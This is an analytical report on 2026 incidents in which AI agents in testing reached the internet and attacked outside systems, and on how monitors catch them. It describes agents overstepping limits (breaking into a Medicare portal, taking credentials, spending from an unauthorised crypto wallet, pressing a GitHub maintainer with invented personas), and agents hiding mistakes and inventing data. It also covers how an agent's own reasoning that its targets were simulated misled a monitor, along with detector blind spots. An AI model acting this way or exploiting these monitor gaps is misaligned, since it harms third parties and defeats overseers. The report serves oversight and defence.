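The first stage suits a search for attacks on outside organisations, since an agent can hardly attack one without connecting to it. It is less suited to finding misuse inside Anthropic's own network. The phrase "similar or worse severity" also does not rule out milder incidents, and Anthropic gives no count of them.

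### What finding four out of four proves

Anthropic already knew about four incidents, so the second search also served as a test of its own detection rate. It found all four, though that is a very small sample.

Suppose the search has a chance s of catching any one incident, and that the four were a random sample of all such incidents. The chance of catching all four is then s⁴, which is 66% if s is 90% and 13% if s is 60%. It falls to 5% when s is 0.05 to the power 1/4, or about 47%. By the usual 95% standard, catching all four is therefore compatible with a detection rate that low.

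The four were not a random sample, which mostly weakens the result. Anthropic knew about them only because earlier searches had caught them, and an incident that one AI-assisted search catches is likely to be easy for another. Incidents that were hard to recognise would have been missing from both the test and the results. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the second search. The four were also conspicuous, with runs that lasted 10 to 34 hours and sometimes took around 2,000 actions. The true detection rate for incidents nobody has found could therefore be below 47%.

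On the other hand, Anthropic's claim covers only severe incidents, and a severe attack probably leaves more evidence in a transcript than a trivial one. The January incident was also not subtle. Anthropic missed it at first because its search had not included the relevant transcripts, and found it soon after looking at them.

Anthropic can still reasonably say that its agents were not breaking into outside organisations by the dozen in the runs it searched, though it can't say that the four were the only cases. If the search had a 47% chance of catching each hidden incident and there were five, it would miss them all only about 4% of the time, so five or more hidden incidents of this kind would be unlikely. With a 25% chance, the same reasoning would rule out only eleven or more.

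Anthropic could now run a larger test. It has since built simulations of a faulty capture-the-flag exercise, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 120 of 150 runs (82%). If the two-stage search flagged all of those, the lower limit on its detection rate would rise from 47% to about 98%, at least for simulated incidents.

All of these figures assume that the search misses each incident independently. If some feature of a transcript misled Claude every time, the search could have missed any number of incidents that shared it.

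### When the agent's reasoning misleads a reviewer

Anthropic also tested its offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event using Claude Opus 4.8 and then a second filter. It ran the monitor on the three incidents from July and concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the most worrying one, which involved Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of that agent's actions.

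Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the instructions, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

Removing the reasoning does not always help the monitor. In the research model's run, the monitor caught the incident only because the agent had noticed the harm it was doing and written this down. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing. A company could run the monitor on both versions of each transcript and investigate if either is flagged, but it would then have to deal with the false alarms from both.

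People at Anthropic made the same mistake as the monitor. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, largely because Claude had written that it believed its targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that description and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. By then it had shown the results of Mythos 5's tool calls, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had drawn that conclusion from the results of about 1% of its actions.

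The wider search did find the Mythos 5 incident again, so its second stage was either harder to mislead or had better instructions, but Anthropic doesn't say which.

### The UK AI Security Institute's alert

While Anthropic was reading old transcripts, Mythos 5 was attacking people during a test in Britain run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had given several models a hacking exercise, left internet access open so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

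AISI's *Incident Report* says that on the morning of 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

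AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, using both software and experts, and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press a maintainer of the project to accept its code, but the maintainer refused.

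The response was fast, but the activity had started on 25 July, so the detection delay was up to three days. AISI acknowledges that it noticed the traffic "through general monitoring after the fact" and had no system built to monitor the test as it ran. The alert was also triggered by the Tor traffic, a side effect of the attack. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that this traffic looked strange because the agents already had legitimate internet access. Messages to a maintainer over an ordinary connection would have looked much like permitted use.

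The three days mattered because the runs were not isolated from each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Stopping the runs earlier could have prevented some of the 19 actions.

AISI says it has not identified any resulting harm, and its technical report, as quoted by Willison, includes the qualifier "to the best of our knowledge". Its evidence about what the agents did is strong, because 122 runs are few enough to review in full. But evidence of harm to the people who received malicious files would be on their own machines, which AISI's transcripts don't cover. AISI has contacted those affected and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left behind, which gives outsiders some chance to report damage. It also began auditing its past tests for similar unnoticed behaviour.

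Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts but did not report this incident, although it seems at least as serious as some of the four. This is probably because AISI held the incident's transcripts. A developer that searches only its own records will miss what its model does in someone else's tests.

The AISI runs would be a fairer test of Anthropic's search than the four incidents, because a network alert and AISI's own review uncovered those runs. Anthropic has all nine Mythos 5 transcripts, since its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, covers them. If its search flagged all nine, that would rule out a detection rate below 72% at the 95% confidence level. However, the runs would be weaker evidence than nine unrelated incidents, because they came from one model and one exercise.

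They would also be a hard test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies and warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

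### Meta's disclosure and OpenAI's 19 cases

In early August Meta announced that one of its models had got online during a security test and exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular had run this test too. It called the problem the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Meta did not say how it had found the incident. It promised a report at the end of its investigation, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

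Irregular told Reuters that there were "no current open issues". It was better placed to say this than its customers Anthropic and Meta, which each had only their own transcripts. But the statement is about whether the fault still exists. To show that the fault had caused no other break-ins, Irregular would have to say how many customers had used the faulty set-up and whether someone had searched all their runs.

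In early September, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German programmers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the day after the researchers published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. On 16 September, it published six reports of misbehaviour during training or testing, including attempts to hide mistakes and invent data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

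By mid-October OpenAI's list had grown to 19 cases, which are unrelated to AISI's 19 actions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most of the cases happened in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. The four newest cases all dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this in September, at least 67 days later. The agent's written reasoning at the time had raised the question of whether it had permission, so the transcript contained a clear warning.

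In another case, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. A second model graded the agent's work but did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem, marking some of the responses correct and others incorrect. The Medicare access, which also happened in June, was discovered late too, and Australia learnt of it in September.

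Forlini doesn't report how OpenAI found each case. Many of the discoveries came in August and September, which suggests that OpenAI searched its old records after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its training and testing traffic. The latest case on the list, from 6 October, was found and published within ten days.

The list can't show whether this large apparent improvement is real, because a case from October that takes three months to find could not appear on a list published in October. Every recent case on the list must have had a short delay, however slow OpenAI's detection is on average. For the same reason, the small number of cases after June doesn't show that the agents had begun to behave better. A fair comparison would need the same list a year later, with the date of each action and of its discovery.

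### Searching records and stopping an agent

Searching stored records lets investigators ask questions that had not occurred to anyone at the time. Before July, Anthropic did not know that its supposedly sealed tests were open to the internet. Once it suspected this, it could check months of runs in a day, but only because it had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 30 days, its usual period for customers' data, there would have been no transcripts of the April break-ins to search. Even six months, the minimum that the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems, would have been too short for the January incident.

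By the time of the search, the agents had already taken the data. How long a live monitor would have had to stop them varied greatly between incidents. Anthropic published timelines for three of the incidents by action number, so the times below are estimates that assume evenly spaced actions and a run of 10 to 34 hours.

| Agent | First clear warning | First serious harm | Time to react |
|---|---|---|---|
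| Mythos 5 | Reaches the internet, action 30 | Publishes the malicious package, about action 1,395 | 7 to 25 hours |
| Research model | Tests whether the internet is real, action 597 | Starts breaking into other systems, action 772 | 1.3 to 4.5 hours |
| Opus 4.7 | Finds the real company, action 1,816 | Starts downloading users' email addresses, action 1,841 | 7 to 25 minutes |

An on-call engineer who responded the next morning could still have stopped Mythos 5. OpenAI announced a standard in March for its own coding agents, under which an alert reaches a person within 30 minutes. That would have been too late for Opus 4.7. In a case like that, the monitor needs to be able to halt the run without waiting for a person.

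The agents in Anthropic's tests were not supposed to be online at all, so software could have stopped a run at the first outside connection without judging what the agent meant to do. Anthropic has since set up monitors that halt a run when an agent probes the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It reports that such monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, though it built them after it knew what had happened.

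AISI could not have used that rule in July, because it allowed its agents online. A live monitor there would have had to distinguish downloading a tool from attacking a third party. AISI has since promised monitoring that can block forbidden actions as they happen, and tighter controls on internet access. Tighter controls make monitoring easier because they leave fewer connections to interpret.

Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks, like OpenAI's, are little help in tests where hacking is the task. They would have blocked the three July incidents, but they trigger within the first 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words), probably because the instructions describe an attack. Anthropic doesn't use them in these tests because they flag too much.

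Anthropic also tried a more selective filter, auto mode, which checks each action its coding agent proposes and refuses the dangerous ones. Auto mode would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks this last figure may be low because the research model's run looked unusually like a normal exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow. In a few trial continuations, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone after a refusal.

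## June to December 2026: the dispute over Australia's Medicare portal

OpenAI found the Medicare access while searching its old records after the Hugging Face break-in. Often only the developer publishes an account of such an incident, but here the Australian government and outside researchers did too. The three accounts relied on different records. OpenAI has the agent's transcript, Services Australia has the server, and the researchers had archived copies of the website.

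OpenAI had given an experimental model the ordinary task of working out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI never meant to release the model, and ran it without the full safeguards of its public products. It wanted the model to use published statistics, but the model had trouble finding them.

### From the access to the announcement

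The best source for the dates is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. The table below mostly follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on those documents. All times are Australian.

| Event | Date | Days since access |
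|---|---|---|
| Agent gets into the portal | 19 June, about 4–5am | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has a written record of it | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42am | 83 |
| Staff find the email | 11 September, 2.12pm | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 19 September | 92 |
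| Albanese tells the public | 24 September | 97 |

Albanese dated the access to 18 June, the date in the United States, when it was already 19 June in Australia. OpenAI first told Australia on 10 September, just under 83 days later. Counting from 18 June gives 84 days because it mixes an American date with an Australian one. OpenAI says it discovered the incident in mid-August, and the documents show that it had recorded it by 12 August, which may still have been 11 August in California. OpenAI therefore took at most about 54 days to detect the incident, then waited at least 29 more before telling anyone in Australia.

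OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned it was better to send partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

The government lost time as well. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of that inbox. They started investigating the flaw after the weekend and confirmed it the next day. The prime minister's office and the officials who coordinate the national response to cyber incidents heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

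### Three accounts of the same visit

The government's version comes from the official transcript of Albanese's announcement, *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026). He said that the agent had got around blocks and reached both public and non-public files. Services Australia had also told him that the agent wrote files to an internal server. He described the portal's contents as non-sensitive statistics and said there was no evidence that the incident had affected any individual.

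Martin offered a more innocent explanation for most of this. The portal had required no login for over a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page, but also guest access, which signed in any visitor automatically. The site's own code sent people looking for statistics to guest access, and the same code may have published the internal file names. As for the written files, since at least 2018 the portal had saved a chart image in a temporary folder whenever someone asked for a chart. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was still unclear whether this was a hack "in the normal sense of the term".

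OpenAI gave its fullest public account on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which Gibson quotes at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI wrote that the model found a way to gain non-public access, ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. It also read source code, still looking for the figure on skin medicines. OpenAI had been more specific about the files in the email of 10 September. The model had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password, and had created a small test file and read it back.

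This makes the most innocent explanation hard to accept. A statistics portal should draw charts for any visitor but should not run their commands. Someone reading the transcript is unlikely to mistake a test file for a chart. OpenAI also had good reason to play the episode down, so its admissions are stronger evidence than its reassurances.

Martin may still have been right about how the agent got in, since guest access would explain why it needed no password. But the archived code he linked to dates from April 2025, 14 months before the visit, and Services Australia could have changed it in that time. If guest access was still on, the agent may have entered with permission and then gone well beyond what that permission allowed.

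Albanese did not say which website had repeatedly blocked the agent. According to Information Age, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare portal. Some or all of the blocks may therefore have been at the institute. That would explain how the agent could be refused repeatedly and then get into a portal that asked for no password.

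### The credentials in OpenAI's two statements

In its September email, which Information Age quotes, OpenAI said it had "found no evidence" of access to credentials, personal information or individual patients' records. It also reported no sign that the model had deleted anything or kept a way to regain access. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI listed credentials among what the model had retrieved.

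OpenAI's reviewers may have overlooked a password in the settings files, parts of which the model had read, or OpenAI may have changed what it counted as a credential. Its agents also visited a crime-mapping tool in New South Wales, which OpenAI says normally supplies credentials to visitors' browsers. Credentials given to every visitor are not very secret. If the Medicare credentials were of this kind, the email was roughly right in substance, but if they included an administrator's password, it was badly wrong. OpenAI's statement doesn't give enough detail to establish which kind they were.

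OpenAI had evidence from the run and at least 29 days to study it, so if this was a real miss, a missing record was probably not the cause. A miss would also make the email's other reassurances less trustworthy, because they came from the same review. Suppose a reader thought the review was equally likely to be careful, with a 5% chance of such a miss, or hasty, with a 50% chance. Learning of one miss would raise the probability that the review was hasty from 50% to 91%.

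The claim about patient records is probably more reliable than that calculation suggests. Reviewers would have looked hardest for medical data, and OpenAI repeated the claim when it corrected the one about credentials.

### The records that would settle each point

| Disputed point | Record needed | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the portal refuse the agent's requests? | Web server log, with the response to each request | Services Australia |
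| Did the agent recognise that it was going beyond its permission? | Transcript, including any reasoning | OpenAI |
| Did the site direct visitors to guest access on the day? | Copy of the site's code from 19 June | Services Australia |
| Did the owner intend the files to be private? | Access policy and the guest account's permissions | Services Australia |
| Were the written files charts, tests or something else? | File system history, with names, times and contents | Services Australia |
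| Which credentials did the agent take? | Results of its tool calls | OpenAI |
| Did anyone use them afterwards? | Login records of the systems that accept them | Services Australia, and any other owner of such a system |

Several of these records are weak evidence on their own. A web server log usually shows the time, the visitor's address, the page requested and a response code, but often not the contents of a submitted form. OpenAI says the model sent its instructions through the public reporting page, so the log might show only that someone had used that page, as any visitor could. The transcript would show what the agent sent, and comparing the times in the two records would show which log entries came from the agent.

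The response codes matter because "block" can mean several things. A "forbidden" response means the server refused the request, while a "not found" response or an internal error may just mean that something failed. An agent that tries another route after an error has done nothing wrong yet, but the same step looks much worse after a clear refusal. The transcript would also show whether the agent treated the response as a refusal.

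Some of the server's records may no longer exist. If the portal kept its logs for 90 days, a common limit, the entries for 19 June would have expired on 17 September. Staff would have had six days after finding the email to save a copy, and Albanese announced the forensic investigation a week after that deadline. Repairs could also have destroyed evidence, because Services Australia's staff were fixing and hardening the system while they investigated, and such work can overwrite files or their dates unless someone copies the disk first.

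Even with perfect logs, investigators would need the access policy, because a log can show that a key worked, but only the system's owner can say who was allowed to use it. OpenAI's agents also found an exposed access key for a reporting system at the Victorian health department and used it to retrieve settings and survey totals. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depends on the policies of the agency that runs the system. If the agency never wrote down who could use the key, it has to decide after the event, when it has an interest in the answer.

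### Personal data and misuse

Both Albanese and OpenAI have stressed that the agent did not get personal data. OpenAI's statement said both that individual patient or client records "were not accessed" and that its review to date had found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed. The first claim needs stronger evidence than the second.

A list of everything the server held would show whether the agent could have read patient records there. If the portal stored only totals, such as spending by area, the agent could not have done so, even if the logs missed some of its activity. But if one of the credentials opened a database of individual patients, investigators would also need that database's login records before they could rule out access to personal data.

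"Nothing was misused" is a much broader claim. It is false by OpenAI's own account if misuse includes taking internal files and writing to somebody else's server without permission. The agent was looking for a statistic and may have done very little damage, but it still had no permission to run commands.

It is still unclear whether there was any further misuse, and the credentials matter most for this question too. OpenAI could search its other transcripts for the exact passwords or keys, since in July its agents found and used a signing key that other agents had left in shared storage six days earlier. Services Australia could replace the credentials and check every login that used them since 19 June. Neither check depends on whether the original files contained personal data, so an organisation that investigated only privacy could easily skip both.

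### What the inquiries had found by December

The government started two investigations. One is a forensic inquiry into what happened and which other systems the agent affected, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency. The other was a review by a taskforce under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the taskforce covered reporting rules, information sharing, the law and the protection of government systems. The taskforce's main job was to judge how well Australia was prepared, and its review is unlikely to settle what each file on the server was.

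PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in timing and method, though the company had since cooperated constructively. It also criticised the government, whose well-tested procedures for malicious attacks were not designed to identify a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the case was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early. Something similar had happened inside OpenAI in May, when news of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response.

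The review concluded that the incident mattered more for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness than for its immediate effects. That conclusion is consistent with a small intrusion, but it doesn't show which account of the access is right.

Albanese became more confident about privacy between September and November. In September he had said that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage". Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that by 10 November he was speaking of a "clear indication" that the agent had obtained nothing involving people's personal details. The forensic investigation does not appear to have produced a separate public report by early December, so outsiders can't check how much of this confidence comes from new evidence.

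The government accepted all 18 of the taskforce's recommendations. The taskforce recommended considering compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents, but according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian's report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident.

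One recommendation is that officials explore making it an offence for a company to develop a model that does harm if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. This would partly avoid the argument about whether the agent "hacked" the portal, because a court would look at the company's precautions, which the company should have recorded, and would have less need to decide what the agent understood. Prosecutors would still have to show that the agent's conduct was harmful, which could be difficult when it took statistics and the owner itself calls the effect on privacy minor.

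A parliamentary committee wants independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). If those experts could read transcripts, a government would no longer have to rely entirely on the developer's summary. They would also need the power to compare the transcripts with the victim's logs, since in this case neither record is enough by itself.

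### Can a website's owner recognise an agent?

Services Australia has a security operations centre that works around the clock, but the tabled documents show that its staff started to investigate only after they found OpenAI's email, 84 days after the access. Kwon agreed at the October hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email. His answer suits OpenAI because it makes the late notice look more valuable, but the timeline supports him.

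A website owner's log is poor evidence of who is visiting. It may include the name of the visitor's software, but the software supplies that name and can give a false one. The network address can also mislead. OpenAI says its agents collected data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare partly through other companies' browsing and download services. For those visits, the institute's log would probably show the service's address rather than OpenAI's.

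Recognising an attack is easier than identifying the attacker. Martin describes work by Transluce, a non-profit research lab, which found traces of agents probing three sites in May and June: the Australian institute, the University of New Mexico's digital library and Data USA, a site for American public statistics. The agents used known attack techniques while doing ordinary data retrieval. Transluce linked them to groups of agents that researchers had previously attributed to OpenAI.

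The traces came from urlquery.net, a service that checks web addresses and publishes the results, not from the three sites' own logs. OpenAI then confirmed part of the finding, saying that much of the activity seemed to overlap with cases already under investigation and that it had contacted the two American organisations. It later admitted that agents had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian institute, which also fits what Transluce found. The finding makes the Medicare visit look less innocent, because agents linked to the same company were using real attack techniques elsewhere in the same period.

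These cases don't show how often owners notice agents without help. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, and asking each whether it had already seen the activity would give a rough detection rate. The rate would probably vary widely with how much the agent did. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within three days, but they had taken over servers and made thousands of attempts. An agent that reads a few files through a public reporting page leaves far less evidence.

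Developers could help the owner by attaching a signed identifier to every request that names the company and the run. An owner who saw something odd could then ask the developer for the matching transcript. The developer's network equipment should add the identifier, because an agent that controlled it could leave it off. Any browsing service in between would have to pass it on.

Without such a label, the most practical method is to match times. Once OpenAI says the access happened between four and five in the morning on 19 June, an analyst at Services Australia has one hour of logs to read instead of the roughly 2,000 hours that passed before staff found the email. Website owners who start with a strange log entry have a harder search, because they don't know which company to ask. Anthropic told the October hearing that it had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems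 and found none. Website owners have almost no way to check that from their own logs.

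## Autumn 2026: real-time detectors and their error rates

Services Australia would have needed an alarm in the early hours of 19 June to stop the agent in its portal. By autumn 2026, companies had four kinds of detector that could raise an alarm while an agent was still running. Security sensors monitor logins, network traffic and individual machines. A second AI model can read the agent's transcript as it grows. A small classifier called a probe can read the internal activity of the model behind the agent. Monitors with memory can link activity across many accounts. A website's owner can usually use only the sensors, because the other three need access to the transcript or the model.

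| Detector | What it reads | Speed | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security sensors | Logins, connections, programs and files | Usually seconds or minutes | Staff time for alerts | Misuse with valid passwords and ordinary tools |
| Second model | Instructions, tool calls, results and reasoning | After each step, or after the session | Running another large model | Misleading text, and anything outside the transcript |
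| Probe | The model's internal activity | At every token the model reads or writes | Labelled training data | Kinds of misuse missing from its training |
| Account-linking monitor | Scores and excerpts from many accounts | Almost no delay for most requests | Keeping users' data | Misuse spread over several companies' services |

According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and researchers do not yet understand their limits well. Published error rates mostly come from tests that developers or academics built themselves.

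### Sensors on logins, networks and machines

Identity sensors check who logs in and what permissions an account gains. Network sensors check which addresses a machine contacts and how much data it sends. Host sensors run on the machine itself and check its programs and files. Each kind detected something in July 2026. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned identity, AISI's staff noticed the Tor traffic on their network, and software that watches running programs reacted during the attack on Hugging Face.

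UK AISI describes another case, in which a set-up error made a hacking test impossible to solve. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure, which set off an ordinary security alert. The institute reports no damage or leak.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the two main ways sensors work. Signature detection compares activity with a list of known attacks. It is fast but misses attacks that are not on the list. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for a user or machine and reports anything unusual. It can catch a new kind of attack, or an employee who abuses legitimate access, but it also reports unusual activity that is harmless. The State Department's "Big Yellow Taxi" rule worked this way and had raised false alarms before it caught Storm-0558.

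Anomaly detection is harder with AI agents because a company's own agents constantly do unusual things. A detector trained to treat this behavior as normal will also miss some misuse.

Sensors cost little to run, but they can't detect an action's purpose. In the sales report example, a sensor would report both the engineer's agent and the thief's agent, or neither. A sensor that has stopped working also reports nothing, so a monitor outage must trigger an alarm.

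### A second model that reads the transcript

A model that reads the transcript could tell the engineer's agent from the thief's, because the transcript shows what each was asked to do. If the software holds each tool call until the model has read it, the model can also block the harmful ones. But having a second large model read every step takes computing power and slows the agent down.

Such monitors are good at recognising misuse but much worse at identifying when it starts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 simulated transcripts. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent. In others, the user's request is harmless but an email or web page contains a malicious instruction, an attack known as prompt injection.

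Each harmful transcript is labeled with a "harm window", which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a password-stealing email and mails out the stolen data at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within this window.

The table shows three of the set-ups, all using Google's Gemma 4 model as the monitor. AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The two middle columns show results when false alarms are allowed on up to 10% of harmless transcripts.

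| What the monitor judges | Split-up requests: AUC | Flagged at all | First flag in the harm window | Prompt injection: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| The agent's current action, in context | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
| Passages that a first model picks out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |

The first monitor does no better than chance on prompt injection, probably because the researchers' harmless transcripts contain the same malicious instructions as the harmful ones, except that the agent ignores them. A monitor that judges the whole conversation detects harmful content in both sets, while one that judges the agent's actions can distinguish them by whether the agent obeyed. The first monitor does very well on split-up requests, so a company that tested it only on those would have missed this weakness.

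Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. Early flags are better than late ones for preventing harm, so the 17% to 50% in the table understates how often these monitors could have stopped an attack. But an early flag may interrupt legitimate work. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags and found that many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and that one was raised when nothing harmful had appeared in the conversation.

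On most of the models tested, monitors that judge actions also flagged 28 to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step. A security team might want to know that someone made a harmful request, but it shouldn't count these conversations as misuse by the agent.

The exact timing scores deserve some caution. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated all the tools. Other models marked where the harm began in the split-up attacks, and in a check of 40 transcripts, two of those models chose the same message only 67.5% of the time. A benchmark like this also can't show how well a monitor would do against someone trying to evade it.

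Monitors of this kind often read the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that this reasoning is becoming a weaker signal as models grow more capable.

### A probe inside the model

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, before predicting the next token. A probe uses some of these activations to estimate how likely it is that something harmful is happening. The model has already done most of the computation, so the probe can score every token and raise an alarm halfway through a sentence. Only whoever runs the model can use a probe.

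Reflection AI recently built a detector called the Iris Cyber Probe for its own model, Beam. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with about 350,000 parameters, which is tiny compared with a language model. It keeps a running summary of the conversation, so its score for a request to wipe a disk can depend on what came before.

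The probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages from agent sessions. The sessions came from real use, outside suppliers, and an automated attacker that tried to get agents to help with hacking. A language model divided each session into passages and labelled them by working through a fixed set of policy questions. Labelling passages separately teaches the probe to flag a harmful request but not the refusal that follows it.

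The test used 6,282 other sessions, 2,828 of which contained something harmful. Alfano and colleagues set each detector to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a separate sample. The probe then detected 93.1% of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor using Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. The probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless test sessions, slightly more than intended.

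The comparison favours the probe in some ways. The probe was trained on a million examples labelled by the same procedure as the test examples, while Kimi K3 was given a general prompt and processed each passage once. With similar training, a text monitor might have come much closer to the probe's performance. Alfano and colleagues also excluded passages the labelling model couldn't classify, which are presumably the hardest.

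The 93.1% is a share of passages, while the 5.44% is a share of sessions. Harmful sessions had almost nine harmful passages each on average, and one flag is enough to alert somebody, so the probe probably catches more than 93.1% of harmful sessions. Catching a session would not help if the first flag came after the damage.

On other tests the results were mixed:

- **Ordinary coding.** The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, about a tenth of its rate on the main test, whose harmless sessions were harder to judge. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03%, although it scored whole sessions instead of watching continuously.
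- **Single requests.** When each harmful request stood alone, the text monitors did better at low false alarm rates. The probe caught 78.7% and flagged 5.7% of harmless security questions, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%.
- **Recorded attacks.** An automated attacker had succeeded against Beam in 8.27% of its attempts. With the probe running, only 0.56% would have succeeded without a flag. The attacker had not been up against the probe, so it had no chance to adapt.

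The announced loss of output is 0.6% with 64 people using the model at once. That figure is for a setup that adds a fifth graphics processor (GPU) for the probe to the four that run Beam, so output per GPU falls by about 20%. If the probe shares the original four, the loss is 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rises from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Sharing is better for a company short of chips, but either setup adds little overhead for a probe that checks every token.

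The probe detects only hacking. Alfano and colleagues say that extending it to another area, such as biological weapons, would need new training data and a separate evaluation. They also leave open whether it would work on a model that was trying to avoid detection. A probe produces only a score, so somebody still has to read the session to find out what happened.

### Fifty thousand false alarms

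A false alarm rate of 5% is too high for real traffic, where misuse is rare. Axelsson assumed that a small office network logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector catches both and raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless events, it raises about one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless events, it raises about 100 a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real.

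How far staff can trust an alarm depends much less on the detection rate than on the false alarm rate. In Axelsson's example, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of alarms that are real only from 66% to 58%. He concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

The same calculation works for agents. In an example with invented traffic, a company has one million agent sessions, 100 of which involve misuse, and its detector catches 93% of those.

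| False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.56% | 93 | about 5,600 | 1.6% |
| 0.09% | 93 | about 900 | 9% |
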